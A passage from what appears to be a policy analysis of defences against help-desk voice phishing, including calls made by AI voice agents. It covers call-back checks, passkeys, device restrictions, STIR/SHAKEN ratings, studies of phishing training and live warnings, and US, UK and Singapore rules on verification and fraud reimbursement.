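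Finally, the company should notify Maria of the change somewhere the attacker can't delete the message, such as in a message to her manager. The January attackers deleted emails about new devices. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for government systems, also require clear instructions for reporting a mistake, which could include a button that quickly cancels the new device. A notification inconveniences honest callers almost not at all, but it limits the damage only if someone reads it in time.

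The procedure must also cover callers who fail it. *Attack on the helpdesk*, advice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes callers who mention an angry boss or have a baby crying in the background. A fixed rule lets the worker refuse the reset without deciding whether the caller's situation is real.

If a hypothetical company handles 20,000 resets a year and spends 20 minutes of staff time checking each one, the checks cost about $233,000 a year at $35 an hour. MGM lost about $100 million, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of that size every 400 years.

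### Why a passkey stops a relayed login

Phishing-resistant MFA can protect an employee who is already on the phone with an attacker and looking at a copied login page, which a careful help desk can't do.

When an employee registers a passkey or security key with a site, the device creates a matching pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key secret and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge along with the address of the page in the browser, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

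A copied page has the wrong address, so the device has no key for it. Passing on the real site's challenge wouldn't help the attacker, because the real site would reject a response tied to the wrong address.

Codes and push approvals aren't tied to an address in this way, so attackers can relay them. The FBI and CISA say phishing-resistant methods also withstand SIM swaps and "push bombing", in which an attacker sends prompts until the employee accepts one.

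A company gets the full benefit of passkeys only if it turns off weaker login methods. Mandiant recommends removing text messages, phone calls, push notifications and emails as proofs of identity. An attacker may then ask the help desk to restore them, and NCSC New Zealand reports that callers ask to switch to text messages. Passkeys therefore make the reset procedure more important.

Registration needs protection too. NIST warns that when a code is used to link a new device, an attacker can trick someone into using the attacker's code or handing over their own code. A call about a supposed move to passkeys, like the ones BlackFile's callers made, would be a plausible pretext for either.

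### How device checks stopped an attacker at ReliaQuest

A company can also limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen login. On 22 August 2026 an attacker called several employees of ReliaQuest, a security company, each time posing as a named member of its security team. One employee entered a password on a copied login page and approved a push notification, according to ReliaQuest (2026).

The attacker got into a ReliaQuest employee's dashboard, a page with links to the company's applications, but couldn't open any of them because ReliaQuest lets only its own devices connect. The company then ended the attacker's sessions, expired the password and reset every authentication factor.

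A similar mistake at Odido led to the theft of millions of customer records. ReliaQuest doesn't say whether the caller was a human or an AI, and the device check would have worked the same way against either.

ReliaQuest sells security services, so it has an interest in saying its defences worked. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* reported that the attackers disputed the company's account. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign*, a bulletin for health organisations, calls the extortion claims unsubstantiated, but it seems to rely on ReliaQuest's own findings. ReliaQuest's account is still fairly credible because it includes the embarrassing admission that an employee fell for the call.

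Device checks fail if the attacker can work through the employee's computer. Scattered Spider has done this by posing as IT staff and getting employees to run remote-access software. The FBI and CISA therefore recommend allowing only approved programs to run. Device checks also inconvenience contractors and employees who use personal computers. Mandiant suggests giving such devices a limited web view without downloads, which would at least slow a thief.

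### What does a verified phone number prove?

Attackers can make a call appear to come from the company's IT help desk, as Big I New York warned insurance agents in February in *DFS Warns About ‘Vishing’ Cybersecurity Attacks*. To counter this, the United States has a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call and the recipient's phone company checks it.

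The signature comes with one of three ratings. An A rating means the phone company knows its customer and has established the customer's right to use the displayed number. A B rating means it knows the customer but hasn't established that right. A C rating means only that the company passed the call on from somewhere else, often abroad.

Large carriers have had to use the system since June 2021, but only on the internet-based parts of their networks. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so a call that passes through it arrives without one. The rating is also only as reliable as the company that gives it. Lingo, for example, gave the fake Biden calls an A.

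Even a correct A rating doesn't show who is speaking. A thief may have stolen Maria's phone or taken over her number. A criminal can also rent a number and use it openly, and an employee who doesn't know the IT department's number won't notice that the call comes from a different one. An AI agent with a properly registered number can get through the same way.

A call-back is a better check than STIR/SHAKEN because it doesn't depend on the displayed number. STIR/SHAKEN is more useful for blocking mass calls that display false numbers and for tracing their source.

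### Do training and live warnings help?

The best field trials of security training concern email, and they found little benefit. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who received training after clicking on one had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Most of the trained employees barely looked at the material.

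*Phishing in Organizations* (2022), an earlier 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees of one company, found that such training didn't make people more resistant to phishing and may even have made them more likely to fall for it. But warnings on suspicious emails did help.

In the ViKing experiment, the strongest warning more than halved disclosure of sensitive information, which seems to contradict the training trials. But those participants had just read the warning and had little else to think about. Odido's warning to its staff failed within a day.

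A live warning could reach people when they need it. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested live warnings on 98 people who heard a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, based on real Korean scams. One group got no warning. Another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. The third got AI predictions of what the scammer would say next, at every stage of the call. The table shows how suspicious participants said they were at the last three of five stages.

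| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Warnings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a recorded investigation | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

In the last two stages, warnings throughout the call raised suspicion by 1.0 and 1.3 points compared with no warning, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Kim and colleagues found that a single warning made no significant difference, and they conclude that repeated warnings work better. Their data give little support for that conclusion. The single warning couldn't have had any effect before it appeared, and afterwards that group was almost as suspicious as the one with repeated warnings. With about 33 people in each group, the gaps of 0.27 and 0.10 points between these two groups could easily be chance.

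The experiment also measured suspicion rather than behaviour. Participants knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer, and they had no money to lose. Someone can be very suspicious of a supposed prosecutor and still be too frightened to hang up.

A warning also has to come early enough. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026), in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, trained models to forecast whether a scammer was about to ask for personal information or money. In their 5,645 AI-generated Chinese scam calls, the scammer spoke only about six times on average, and 86% of the calls included an attempt to get information. The best models were very good at predicting which calls would include such an attempt. But the researchers assumed that each call was a scam, which a real warning system would have to work out first, and they didn't test the warnings on people.

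NCSC New Zealand recommends training help-desk staff several times a year, both on procedures and on spotting suspicious behaviour. Given these results, the time is probably better spent practising the procedure, because a worker who always calls back doesn't need to become suspicious first.

### Does any law require these checks?

Most official advice on help-desk checks isn't binding. After the 2025 attacks on Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to review how their help desks authenticate staff, according to the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*. In May 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended requiring extra verification and approval for MFA resets, and confirming identity-related phone requests through a separate channel.

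The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rules have required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for all users of all information systems since November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs*. In February 2026, the department advised the companies it regulates to adopt procedures for verifying callers and to review how they register new MFA methods. In May, it suggested requiring IT approval for new MFA devices, but Insurance Journal reports that this guidance created no new legal requirements.

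The advice may still matter in practice. Cooley's *Looking Ahead*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the department uses such letters to signal how it interprets its binding rules, and that companies must certify each year that they comply. A bank that resets MFA for anyone who gives a plausible reason would be taking a risk when it certifies compliance.

A much older US rule does require something close to a call-back. Since 2007 the FCC has barred phone companies from giving call records to a caller who offers only readily available biographical details. If the caller doesn't have a password, the company must call the customer's number on record or send the records to the customer's address. The FCC adopted the rule because people were using pretexting to get these records. The rule doesn't apply to an ordinary company's help desk, though.

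Other laws make organisations pay for poor checks. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a US bank generally bears the loss from a payment its business customer didn't authorise, unless the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer. This gives banks a good reason to verify payment orders, but it doesn't help a company whose authorised employee sends money to a thief.

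Since December 2024, Singapore has made banks bear the loss from certain phishing scams if they fail to carry out specific checks. Banks must send real-time alerts and block high-risk transactions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token. The scheme excludes victims who read their login details out over the phone, so it would not cover many of the attacks that voice agents are best suited to.

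Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most individuals and small businesses whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, without proof that a bank made a mistake. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to look for effective checks even if no regulator prescribes them.

None of these rules covers a large company whose help desk gives a thief access. Its main options are contracts and lawsuits, such as the one Clorox filed against its help-desk contractor.

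A legal duty to verify callers would be easier to enforce than a disclosure duty. It would bind the organisation that receives the call, which is easier for regulators to find than the caller, whom they probably can't trace. A regulator could also check the help desk's records for a call-back and an approval without having to prove that the caller was an AI.

One objection is that such a duty would punish a company for being the victim of a crime. This is a strong argument against holding companies liable for every successful attack, since a determined impersonator may get past reasonable checks. It is weaker when the company skipped a cheap check that would have protected its customers' data. A more practical worry is that companies afraid of liability will make account recovery so difficult that honest people lose their accounts, especially those without a current ID or a second phone number.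 The duty could reduce this risk by requiring companies to offer an alternative to the stricter checks, such as an in-person visit.

Verification can't replace disclosure when the caller isn't asking for access. Someone who gets a sales call from a retailer's voice agent can confirm that the call comes from the retailer and still not know that the caller is an AI.
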